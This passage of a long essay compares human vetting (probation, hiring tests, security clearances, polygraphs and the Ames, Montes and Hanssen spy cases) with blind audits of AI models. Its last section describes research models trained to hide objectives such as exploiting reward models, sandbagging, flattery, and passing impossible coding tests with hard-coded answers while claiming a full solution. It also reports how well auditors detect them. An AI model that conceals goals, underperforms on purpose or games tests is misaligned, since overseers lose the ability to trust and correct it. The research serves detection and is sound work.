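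Removing someone after probation is much harder, so the end of probation has an effect like that of perpetual vows. Dismissing a permanent employee for poor performance typically took six months to a year, sometimes longer. The employee could then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which in 2013 took an average of 243 days to decide a case.

The chief personnel officers of selected agencies told GAO that supervisors often made no decision during the probationary year. Some supervisors didn't know that a probation was about to end. Others had not seen enough of the recruit's work, because the recruit had spent much of the year in training, rotated through several offices, or worked on a project that used only some of the skills the job required. If nobody acted, the appointment became final, so a recruit could pass without anyone having assessed their work.

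MSPB's *The Probationary Period* (2005) had warned ten years earlier that probation works only if agencies use it to assess people. Some agencies have since set up automatic reminders, and others require a supervisor to decide explicitly whether the person should stay. An executive order of April 2025 reversed the default, so that a probationer's appointment ends unless the agency certifies that keeping the person is in the public interest.

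Agencies dismissed around 3,500 federal employees in 2013 for poor performance, alone or combined with misconduct, and most of them were still on probation. GAO couldn't say how many others resigned before being dismissed, although the personnel officers thought this happened more often than dismissal.

In a 2009 survey, MSPB asked officials handling serious disciplinary cases whether the employee had seemed good during probation. Among officials who had known the employee then, 56% agreed. Closer attention might therefore have helped in up to 44% of these cases, where there may have been warning signs that nobody acted on. But the officials were recalling employees they were now trying to punish, and hindsight may have made early faults look clearer than they were. If so, the share who had looked fine during probation would be higher than 56%.

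The audits mostly concern whether people can do the work. Probation can also reveal dishonesty if a temptation arises during the year, but new recruits rarely handle large contracts. They also know when probation ends, so an official who intends to take bribes has good reason to wait until then.

Federal law addresses the problem of growing power by requiring employees who become supervisors for the first time to serve a second probation. Those who do badly return to a non-supervisory job with no loss of grade or pay. This resembles Carlsmith's advice to test an AI again whenever its abilities increase. The second probation seems to work poorly, however. The personnel officers told GAO that it can be too short for a new supervisor to carry out many of the duties in the agency's appraisal cycle. According to MSPB's *Improving Federal Leadership Through Better Probationary Practices*, the barriers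 that agencies mentioned most were supervisors' unwillingness to act against probationers and the lack of other posts for them.

### How well hiring tests predict performance

Employers, unlike abbots and emperors, have decades of studies comparing candidates' test results with their later work. Psychologists summarise the comparison as a correlation, which they call the test's validity. It is 0 if the scores have no relation to performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly. For many years the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated them in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) and found that most were too high.

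The error came from a reasonable adjustment. Existing employees differ from each other less than applicants do, which makes any test look weaker than it is, so researchers correct the figure upwards. But they estimated the size of the correction from studies of applicants and applied it to every study, although about 80% of the studies tested existing employees. Almost none of those employees had been hired through the test in question, so their scores varied only slightly less than normal and the figures needed little or no correction.

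The last column of the table uses the newer figures to estimate how many of every 100 people who score in the top half on a test would also be in the top half of performers, assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves. If a test did not predict performance at all, the number would be 50.

| Method | 1998 validity | Validity according to Sackett and colleagues | Top-half scorers who perform in the top half |
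|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | .51 | .42 | 64 in 100 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | 63 in 100 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | 61 in 100 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | 60 in 100 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | 60 in 100 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | 56 in 100 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | 52 in 100 |

An employer who hires hundreds of people will do noticeably better with a structured interview than by choosing at random. For any one candidate, though, the best method in the table gets even this crude prediction wrong more than a third of the time. Some psychologists square the correlation, which would mean that structured interviews account for only 18% of the differences in performance. *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* (2024)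 argues for using the correlation itself instead.

The estimates are still being revised. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduced the estimate for cognitive ability to .23 and raised the one for assessment centres, where candidates do simulated tasks, from .29 to .33. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts cognitive ability at .22 in data from this century. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* objects that most of the new estimates were produced simply by removing the correction, and *A reply to commentaries on Revisiting the design of selection systems* defends the decision with the standard formulas. The dispute makes little difference here. Even if the 1998 figure for structured interviews was right, 67 of 100 top-half scorers would be top-half performers,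 compared with 64 under the revised figure.

Integrity tests, questionnaires meant to identify dishonest or unreliable applicants, come closest to testing values. Their validity of .31 is the average of two large reviews, which estimated .44 and .18. About half the studies in the second review were also in the first, and a later attempt to explain the discrepancy failed. Validity also varies a lot between workplaces, and Sackett and colleagues expect it to fall below .05, which is close to useless, in one workplace in ten.

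The outcome in these studies is job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. People who score high on integrity tests therefore tend to get somewhat better ratings, but it would take other evidence to show that they refuse bribes. A worker who steals without getting caught may well have excellent ratings. The ratings are also a shaky measure of performance. Sackett and colleagues assume a reliability of .60, roughly the correlation expected between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees.

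Situational judgment tests bear on the difference between knowing a value and holding it. They describe a problem at work and offer several responses. Some ask what a person should do, which tests knowledge, and others ask what the candidate would do, which is meant to reveal a tendency. Across 96 studies of the first kind and 22 of the second, both had a validity of .26. Perhaps people who know the right response also tend to choose it. It is at least as likely that candidates asked what they would do work out what they should do and give that answer, in which case both kinds of question test knowledge.

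Nobody has good figures for probation itself. The 1998 review gave job tryouts, the nearest equivalent to probation, a validity of .44, which would place tryouts above structured interviews in the revised table. But the number comes from a 1972 technical report on hiring in the petroleum industry, and Sackett and colleagues set it aside because they couldn't establish how many studies or workers it was based on.

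## Security vetting, the polygraph and the brain scanner

Hiring tests give employers a rough idea of how well most recruits will do the job. An intelligence agency also has to find the very few who would hand its secrets to another country, because one such person can undo years of their colleagues' work. Agencies therefore add checks that ordinary employers rarely use.

### How a clearance works

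A security clearance is a government's decision that someone may see secret information. In the United States, an applicant fills in a questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and past jobs. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records, and for the highest clearances they also interview the applicant, neighbours and former colleagues. An adjudicator then weighs the results against published guidelines. The CIA, the National Security Agency and a few other agencies also require a polygraph test, the so-called lie detector, and repeat it every few years.

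The questionnaire mostly covers past dishonesty and weaknesses that a foreign service could exploit, such as heavy debts or a secret affair.

Until recently the government reinvestigated people with a secret clearance every ten years and those with a top secret clearance every five, as Vergun reported in *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Between investigations it relied largely on colleagues and supervisors to report anything odd.

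### Aldrich Ames

Ames joined the CIA as a clerk-typist in 1962, aged 20. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he admitted at his entry polygraph that he and a friend had drunkenly taken a delivery bicycle, and he passed. His background investigation found nothing against him. Both results were probably correct, since Ames dated his first thoughts of espionage to the winter of 1984–85, when he was 43, going through a divorce and worried about debt. In April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information for $50,000. Two months later he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union. In all, ten of the agency's Soviet agents were executed.

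The CIA polygraphed Ames again in May 1986, and his charts showed a reaction when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever tried to recruit him. Ames said that his job involved recruiting Soviets and that he feared they might approach him in Rome, his next post. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. When the FBI read the same charts in 1993, it concluded that nobody had resolved the reaction, and it also saw significant signs of deception on questions about disclosing secrets. The FBI's readers already suspected Ames, which may have helped them see those signs, but the examiner had seen the first reaction in 1986.

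In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames, who had seemed short of money before his posting to Rome, now seemed rich. Ames let people believe that his Colombian wife's family was wealthy, but this colleague knew the couple well enough to know it wasn't. An investigator found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no recorded mortgage and had made three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case. When he came back, his superiors gave him other leads.

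The CIA reinvestigated Ames in the spring of 1991. His colleagues described lunchtime drinking, an unlocked safe and a standard of living far above his salary. One said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took it back. The officer who assessed the file saw no counterintelligence implications in it. The polygraph examiner never saw the file, because the agency ran the test on the day the reinvestigation's results came in. Ames showed no reaction when asked whether he worked for a foreign service, but his responses about concealed contacts with foreigners indicated deception, and the examiner stopped the test after several hours. Four days later a different examiner tested him, and he passed. A CIA officer in Bogotá then reported, on very little information, that the family of Ames's wife was financially sound. By the autumn the investigators had set the inquiry aside.

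Bank records eventually exposed him. In 1992 investigators obtained statements showing about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits that his salary couldn't explain, and they matched many of the deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI then tapped his telephone, searched his rubbish and house, and arrested him in February 1994. Since 1985 he had spent at least $1.4 million, more than four times his take-home pay.

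Another case in the Senate committee's account shows how the same checks can harm someone who isn't spying. In 1988 the CIA investigated an officer who had trouble with routine polygraphs and spent far more than his or her salary. The money came from a spouse's inheritance, but the agency removed the officer from sensitive operations anyway. The only investigator assigned to the losses Ames had caused worked on this inquiry for a year. The case may also have made Ames's story about family money easier to believe.

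The other case is Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA was training for a post in Moscow. He made damaging admissions during a polygraph in 1983, and the agency fired him abruptly. He grew bitter and is believed to have sold what he had learned in training to the KGB, the Soviet security service. The agency had correctly judged him unsuitable, but it couldn't take back what he knew. An AI developer is better placed, because it can delete a model that fails a check or decline to release it.

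### Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen

Ames turned against his employer after more than twenty years, but Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, was already working for Cuban intelligence when she joined in 1985. She opposed US policy in Latin America and took almost no money. She passed a polygraph in 1994, and later said the Cubans had taught her to beat it by tensing her muscles. She came under suspicion that same year, according to The Washington Times (2003), but American counterspies could prove nothing and didn't discover her spying until late 1999. The FBI had intelligence that an unidentified official was working for Cuba, and investigators matched details of that official's travel and purchases to Montes. Agents secretly searched her flat and copied a laptop that still held traces of messages with her handlers. She pleaded guilty in 2002 and received a 25-year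 sentence.

The bank records that caught Ames would have shown nothing remarkable about Montes, who was living on her salary.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, began spying for Moscow in November 1979, three years after he joined the bureau. He spied on and off until his arrest in February 2001, two months before he had to retire, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). He never took a polygraph in his 25-year career, CBS News reported. Moscow paid him $600,000 in cash and diamonds, according to Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier*, and he put some of the cash in a savings account at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. The bureau reinvestigated him only once, in 1996, and the main investigators saw neither his personnel file nor his credit reports, a Los Angeles Times editorial (2003) noted. A commission led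 by William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA, found that the bureau had broken a presidential order requiring staff to disclose their finances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals*.

The FBI had long assumed the spy it was hunting worked at the CIA. It identified Hanssen after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for Moscow's file on the spy, which included a recording of his voice.

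No routine check exposed any of the three. Ames was caught through an investigation of his finances, and the evidence against Montes and Hanssen began with information from the foreign services they were spying for. But famous spies are a biased sample for judging vetting, because they are the people it missed. Senate reports on spies don't cover the applicants it rejected or the people it deterred from applying.

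### What a polygraph records

A polygraph usually records breathing, sweating at the fingertips, pulse and blood pressure. In the most common technique, the examiner mixes relevant questions, such as "Have you given secrets to a foreign government?", with comparison questions meant to make an honest person uneasy, such as "Have you ever lied to someone who trusted you?" In theory, a liar will react more strongly to the relevant questions and an honest person to the comparison questions. The examiner judges truthfulness by comparing the two sets of reactions.

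None of those measurements detects lying directly. A National Research Council committee reviewed the evidence for the US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Its report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), notes that fear of being judged a liar affects the readings, but that honest people feel the same fear. Some evidence suggested that truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups, or who know that others think them guilty, can react much as liars are expected to. Examinees can also deliberately change every recorded signal. An examiner therefore has to infer an emotion from a bodily reaction and then a lie from the emotion, and either inference can be wrong.

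The committee found 57 studies good enough to estimate accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes in which volunteers lied about something they had just done. The median "accuracy index" in the laboratory data was 0.86. This index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truth-teller, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The committee concluded that polygraphs can distinguish lies from truth in such cases at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", if the examinee has no training in beating them.

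Screening employees is harder than investigating a theft. The examiner doesn't know what the person might be hiding, so the questions are broad, and two people who have each left a classified document on a desk overnight may answer differently when asked if they have ever mishandled secrets. Screening applicants also requires guessing whether someone who lies about past drug use is more likely to spy in future, and the committee found no plausible theory connecting the two.

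Defenders of the polygraph can also point out that people confess during tests and that the prospect of a test may deter spying. Ames, for example, told investigators that he might not have decided to spy in April 1985 had he known that he would face a polygraph the next year. But the committee found no evidence that people confess more readily during a real polygraph test than when attached to an inert machine they believe is a polygraph. These benefits depend on what employees believe about the test, and might disappear if they stopped believing it.

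After Ames's arrest, several current and former examiners defended the technique by telling the CIA's inspector general that his tests were invalid because the examiners had been too friendly to make him afraid of being caught. This is hard to reconcile with the FBI's finding that the 1986 charts did contain significant reactions, or with Ames's recollection of being "very anxious and tremendously worried" when he heard about that test. If the examiners are right that the method works only on frightened people, its accuracy depends on the examiner's manner.

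### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even an accurate test can be nearly useless for finding something rare. The National Research Council illustrated this with a hypothetical agency of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it thought screening could achieve. The agency has to choose how strong a reaction counts as a failure. The table compares a strict threshold, which catches most of the spies, with a lenient one, which clears most of the innocent employees.

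| | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Lenient threshold | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the strict threshold, 1,606 people fail. The agency would have to investigate all of them to find eight of the ten spies, and the other two would pass. At the lenient threshold, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The lenient test still classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9% of them and catch no spies.

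Bayes' theorem explains the result. At the strict threshold, 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees fail, so failing multiplies the odds that a person is a spy by five. The odds are 1 to 999 before the test and 5 to 999 after a failure, which is a probability of about one in 200.

When a fault is rare, most alarms will generally be false unless the test's false-alarm rate is even lower than the fault's frequency. The test in this example catches eight spies, so for at least half of those who fail it to be spies, it could wrongly fail no more than eight of the 9,990 loyal employees, or fewer than one in 1,000. The imagined polygraph wrongly fails one in six. The figure of ten spies is hypothetical, and nobody knows the real one. If there are fewer, the results are worse.

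The same test is much more useful on a short list. In 1991 CIA and FBI investigators identified 198 CIA employees who had had access to the cases Ames betrayed, and picked out 29 of them as priorities. Suppose one of those 29 was the spy and none of them had been tested before. The strict test would have an 80% chance of failing him and would also fail four or five innocent people, so about one in six or seven of those who failed would be the spy. Investigators can look closely at a group that small. This is why the committee said that a failed polygraph, if agencies use the test at all, should only trigger further investigation. Doctors also screen for uncommon diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, and investigators have no such test to follow the polygraph.

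AI developers will face the same base-rate problem if they scan millions of ordinary conversations for rare cases of deceit, even if they read a model's activations rather than a person's pulse.

The committee concluded that the polygraph's accuracy is "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". It worried most that officials would trust a pass too much and relax other precautions, much as the CIA had done with Ames in 1991. The Department of Energy later cut the number of employees subject to its tests from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. By contrast, after Hanssen's arrest the FBI began to require employees with access to sensitive national security information to pass a polygraph, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported.

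### Watching records all the time

The three cases also showed the weakness of checking people every five or ten years. Ames received his first Soviet payment in May 1985, and investigators didn't have the records that exposed him until 1992. The United States is now replacing periodic reinvestigations with "continuous vetting", in which computers check criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records at any time while a person holds a clearance. When a check produces an alert, officials assess whether it is valid and investigators gather the facts, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*. Officials may then help the person deal with the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

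All Defense Department staff and contractors with clearances, about 3.6 million people, are enrolled in continuous vetting. In May 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, or DCSA (2026), announced that cleared contractors would no longer need periodic reinvestigations. At the end of June it stopped offering them to almost everyone, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2026) explains that clearance holders still have to update their questionnaire every five years because the government wants current information from them as well as from databases.

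By mid-2026 continuous vetting covered 78% of the people the government means to include. Among staff in "public trust" posts, which carry responsibility but no access to secrets, the share was 54%, double what it had been three quarters earlier. The council plans to finish in September 2028. It rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor", blaming delays in improving continuous vetting. It also reported that the backlog of background investigations grew from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter, partly because investigators had to follow up alerts. Continuous vetting still has the problem of rare faults, since most people with a sudden debt or an arrest aren't spies.

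Automatic financial alerts might have caught Ames sooner. The Treasury had records of his cash deposits of $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986, but nobody at the CIA requested them until 1989. An alert could have prompted questions within months, though Ames generally kept his deposits under $10,000 to avoid creating such records, and one large deposit is easy to explain. Montes would probably have triggered no financial alert in her sixteen years of spying.

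### Scanning the brain for lies

Brain scanners make it less certain that nobody can look into a human mind, which is the usual explanation for why security officers study conduct, records and bodily reactions. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The signal lags the activity by several seconds, and each point in the image typically averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2003 the National Research Council thought that brain measurement had good potential in theory, but that too little was known to say whether it would ever detect deception in real time.

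Two years later Andrew Kozel and colleagues had volunteers take either a ring or a watch and then deny in the scanner that they had taken anything. Using a method developed on 30 earlier volunteers, they correctly identified the stolen object for 28 of 31 new volunteers (90%). In a 2016 experiment by Daniel Langleben and colleagues, 28 volunteers each concealed a number and took both an fMRI test and a polygraph. Experts reading the scans were 24% more likely to detect the concealed number than experts reading the polygraph charts.

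But people can beat the scanner too. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues asked volunteers to conceal their date of birth, and their method identified everyone who did. The researchers then taught the volunteers to make a tiny movement of a finger or toe when certain other dates appeared, and accuracy fell to 33%. Montes had used much the same trick on the polygraph.

These volunteers all lied about something trivial because an experimenter told them to, and they knew nothing would happen if they failed. The brain activity of a spy who has lied for a decade to stay out of prison may be quite different. Even if the 90% figure held outside the laboratory and the false-alarm rate were 10%, scanning the imagined 10,000 employees would flag nine spies and 999 loyal people.

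US courts have been unwilling to accept such evidence. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist in Tennessee accused of defrauding government health programmes, hired a company called Cephos to scan him while he answered questions about the charges. The first scan indicated that he was truthful and the second, about a different set of charges, that he was deceptive. The company blamed tiredness and repeated the second test, which he passed, as Ames had passed on his second try in 1991. A magistrate judge recommended in 2010 that the court exclude the evidence, because nobody knew the method's error rate in real cases and scientists did not generally accept it for that use. The company's founder had also conceded that he couldn't say whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully, only that his answers were truthful overall. A federal appeals court agreed with the exclusion in *United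 States v. Semrau* (2012).

### Reading words from the brain

Other researchers have tried to decode the content of thought. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin scanned three volunteers while each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories, and built a model of how each person's brain responded to meaning. To decode a new story, their program used a language model to propose sequences of words and kept those whose predicted brain response best matched the scan. It recovered the gist of many passages but seldom the exact words. It also worked when a volunteer silently retold a story.

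The decoder needed the volunteer's cooperation at every stage. A decoder trained on one volunteer did barely better than chance on another, and volunteers could defeat their own decoder by counting, naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

Later work needs less training but still requires cooperation. In 2025 Tang and Huth adapted an existing decoder to new people with about an hour of scanning. Participants could watch silent films instead of listening to speech, but they still had to lie still and pay attention.

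In a study published the same year, a Stanford-led team decoded sentences that four people with severe paralysis only imagined saying. The participants already had electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that controls speech movements. The decoder used a vocabulary of 125,000 words and was up to 74% accurate. It also picked up some inner speech that nobody had asked for, for example while participants counted shapes on a screen. To protect privacy, the team tested a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the person imagined a password.

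So the human mind is not completely closed to inspection, although no security service could use these methods on an unwilling employee. The methods also decode what a person is hearing or silently saying, and values are harder to find than words. A decoder showing that Montes was thinking about Cuba would not have revealed her loyalties, because she was the agency's leading Cuba analyst and thought about the country all day for her job.

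In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, tells Mounk that neuroscientists may need five years to look at a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in an artificial network in a few minutes. A developer can examine a model far more closely than a security officer can examine a person, without the model's cooperation and as often as the developer likes. The difficulty in Bau's field is making sense of so much data. He divides the problem into what information a network contains and which of that information it uses. A security officer would want to know the same about an analyst who dislikes her government's policy on Cuba, because most such analysts never let their dislike affect how they handle secrets.

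### What a clearance can establish

A vetting officer knows many more facts about a candidate than a civil service examiner does, but has seen much less of the candidate than a director of novices has. Most of those facts concern money, crime and foreign connections. They would be more help in identifying someone like Ames, who spied for money, than someone like Montes, who spied because of political beliefs she could leave off the form.

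Vetting can give a false pass in the same two ways as the novitiate. Montes pretended from the beginning, while Ames seems to have changed. Candidates also know roughly what the examiners will ask and can get advice from a professional intelligence service, though the advice may not need to be sophisticated. Ames had no training in beating the polygraph, and the KGB told him to relax.

Security agencies have hardly more evidence than religious superiors about whether their judgments were right. They may learn that they cleared a spy only when a foreign intelligence officer sells them a file. According to the National Research Council, agencies that screen with polygraphs don't collect data in a form that would let anyone estimate the test's accuracy. Experimenters know who is lying because they tell some subjects to lie, but those lies may be easier to detect than real ones.

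Someone cleared for a level of secrecy may later move to a job where betrayal would do far more harm. The CIA put Ames in its Soviet counterintelligence branch in 1983, when his new supervisors knew nothing of his drinking and poor performance in Mexico. In October 1990, a year after the report about his money, it moved him to the Counterintelligence Center, where he could see data on American double agents. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that the agency review the access of any employee under suspicion, keep an automated record of what each employee may see, and resume random searches of people leaving its buildings. Ames had been carrying documents out of headquarters in plastic bags, and a guard who looked inside one could have stopped him without judging his character.

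## Blind audits of models with planted objectives

To find out how well its polygraph catches spies, an intelligence agency would have to employ some known spies and have examiners test them without telling the examiners which employees are spies. That would be reckless, but researchers can easily run a similar test on AI models by copying a model, training a hidden fault into the copy, giving it to auditors and deleting it afterwards.

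Researchers call such a copy a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. Whoever planted the fault knows what it is and can check the auditors' answer the same day, whereas human vetting has no such ground truth. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which studies whether one family of training methods makes misbehaviour better or worse, gives two reasons for planting faults. When misbehaviour arises naturally, researchers often don't know the truth about it and can't easily hold other influences constant.

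Researchers can also hide the same fault in several ways and give auditors different tools. The difference between the success rates with and without a tool then measures how much the tool helps, whether or not it reads the model's insides.

### The first blind audit

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues described the first blind audit of this kind in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted the objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which are graders that have learned to imitate human ratings. Because the imitation is imperfect, a model can earn high scores for habits that people dislike. The audited model pursued such scores and hid that it was doing so. Carlsmith warned that a successor could pick up this fault from a flawed grader.

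According to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a public replica of the model was trained on invented documents, demonstrations of the behaviour, and pairs of answers in which the preferred answer kept the objective secret. The replica has 52 separate habits, all serving that one hidden objective.

The documents describe a behaviour without telling the model to adopt it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes an example story in which Oxford researchers discover that reward models across the industry favour things users don't want, and people joke about AI-written recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong. The story's reward models also give very low scores to any answer that blames a model's habits on errors in its training. A model that absorbed the story and pursued high scores would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

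Marks and colleagues had four teams audit the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Four teams are too few to show much about any method. If they were a random sample of possible auditors, the result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Auditors did worse in another auditing game the same year, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which one group trained models to underperform deliberately (called sandbagging) and a second group tried to identify them. Shenoy and colleagues report that ten detection methods, some of which read the models' internals, failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably.

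Later auditors reused two techniques from the 2025 audit. A chatbot normally writes only the assistant's side of a conversation, but an auditor who controls the raw text can make it write the user's next message or continue text that isn't a conversation. Training a model to keep a secret mostly affects how it answers as the assistant, so the secret may appear in these other kinds of text. Both techniques need more control than an ordinary user has, but they produce only text, so auditors who rely on them are still judging the model by its behaviour.

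Once a team has learned a model's planted objective, it can't audit that model again, and skilled auditors are scarce. Researchers at Anthropic therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents later in 2025, still using only the model from the first audit. AuditBench extended the approach to many models.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model made by Meta, to play a fictional model called PRISM-4, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in particular settings, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only praise to people who say they work at Anthropic.

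They planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of copies on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and the other on 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

At first, many of the models described their planted behaviour when asked. To make them harder to audit, the researchers used an automated interrogator to extract these confessions and another model to rewrite the answers without them. They then trained half of the models on the rewritten answers alone. They trained the other half on the original confessions as well, as examples of what to avoid, and this second method concealed the behaviour better. Using two ways of planting and two ways of concealing each of 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

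The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, working as an agent that chose its own next step. It could write up to 25,000 tokens (word fragments, so perhaps 19,000 words) before listing ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if another model judged that any of the ten was a match. This scoring is generous, because an auditor of a real model would not know which of its ten guesses was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

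With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three other black-box tools let it write the opening words of the model's answer (called prefilling), generate the user's messages, or have the model continue plain text. These tools did not improve on chat when used one prompt at a time, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. The researchers then built "scaffolded" versions, in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and ran them all at once. Success rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user messages and 51.6% with prefilling, making these the three best tools in the benchmark.

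Three of the five white-box tools read the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders break an activation down into many features that researchers have labelled. The logit lens shows which words the model would be likely to produce if its computation stopped partway through. An activation oracle is a second model trained to answer questions about the first one's activations. The other two tools steer the model by adding a direction to its activations while it answers. One used a direction associated with honesty, and the other used a direction taken from openings that had drawn out confessions.

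How much these tools helped depended on how the researchers had made the target model. The table compares them with plain chat and with scaffolded text completion, the best black-box tool.

| How the behaviour was planted and concealed | White-box tools, on average | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, weaker concealment | 46.9%, against 40.2% for plain chat | 86.6% |
| Documents, stronger concealment | 3.5 points worse than plain chat | 82.6% |
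| Conversations, weaker concealment | Within 1 point of plain chat | Modest gain over plain chat |
| Conversations, stronger concealment | 3.8 points worse than plain chat | At most 2.1 points better than plain chat |

Activation oracles and confession-based steering were the best of the five methods, and each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models. Steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

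Text completion probably does so well on the first two groups because of how those models were trained. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 tends to write more of them when given an opening line. This effect comes from the planting method, so a developer can't count on it with a fault that nobody planted. On the last group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than plain chat, and the average success rate was 22.2%. If real hidden faults resemble those models, an agent like this one would miss about four in five.

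### When a tool finds evidence and the auditor misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool's output before any agent used it. Some tools that produced good evidence still didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found several causes.

Some agents made little use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. Agents with the prefilling tool often supplied openings that the model would have written anyway.

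Some tools drew the agent away from better leads. Steering a model towards honesty often produced false admissions of faults, and the agent spent its budget investigating them. Agents also did worse with summaries from Petri, an automated tester that runs a model through many staged scenarios. Its standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries tested theories about self-preservation that other agents almost never raised, and they missed behaviours they would have found by simply chatting with the model.

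Some agents saw the evidence but didn't work out what it meant. When given an impossible programming problem, one model with a planted objective wrote code that returned the expected test answers and presented it as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were strong evidence of this behavior, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The CIA failed similarly with Ames, whose unexplained cash was recorded in its files for years.

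Inspecting a model's internals could be decisive when the agent connected what it found to the planted behaviour. One model had been made sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs using plain chat and in 8 of 16 using sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent knew what to ask about. Activation oracles raised the figure to 14, although two of the scaffolded black-box tools reached 15. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. The agent found that behaviour when the scaffolded tool made the model write users' messages, because many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

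The gap suggests that better agents would get more out of the same tools, since Haiku 4.5 is a modest investigator by late-2026 standards. Better-designed tools have already helped. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new honesty-steering tool that found the behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs on models trained on documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool and 42% to 44% without steering. This is a large gain for a method that needs access to activations, but it only matches scaffolded text completion, and these models are the easiest to audit.

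Shenoy and colleagues planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a single small add-on to the weights to make each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. With the add-on attached to the AuditBench models, which had not been part of this training, the agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues compared this with 53% for the next-best tool, but text completion reaches 58.0% in AuditBench's corrected results, so the real lead may be very small.

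The add-on resembles the Jesuits' account of conscience, except that the model's candour comes from training. It also shares some of the account's limits. On the replica of the 2025 model, it drew out 16 of the 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but the model never stated that it was seeking high scores from reward models. An auditor would therefore have learned about odd habits but not the motive behind them. The add-on also produces many false reports, often attributing to a model behaviour from the add-on's own training.

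### The most that inspection can add

AuditBench measures tools and agents together, so a white-box tool may look good only because it prompts the model cleverly, and a black-box method might have done as well. Ziqian Zhong, Aashiq Muhamed and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) designed a benchmark, *Pando*, that separates the benefit of clever prompting from the benefit of examining the model's insides. It contains 720 small models, each making yes-or-no decisions according to a hidden rule that the researchers chose at random.

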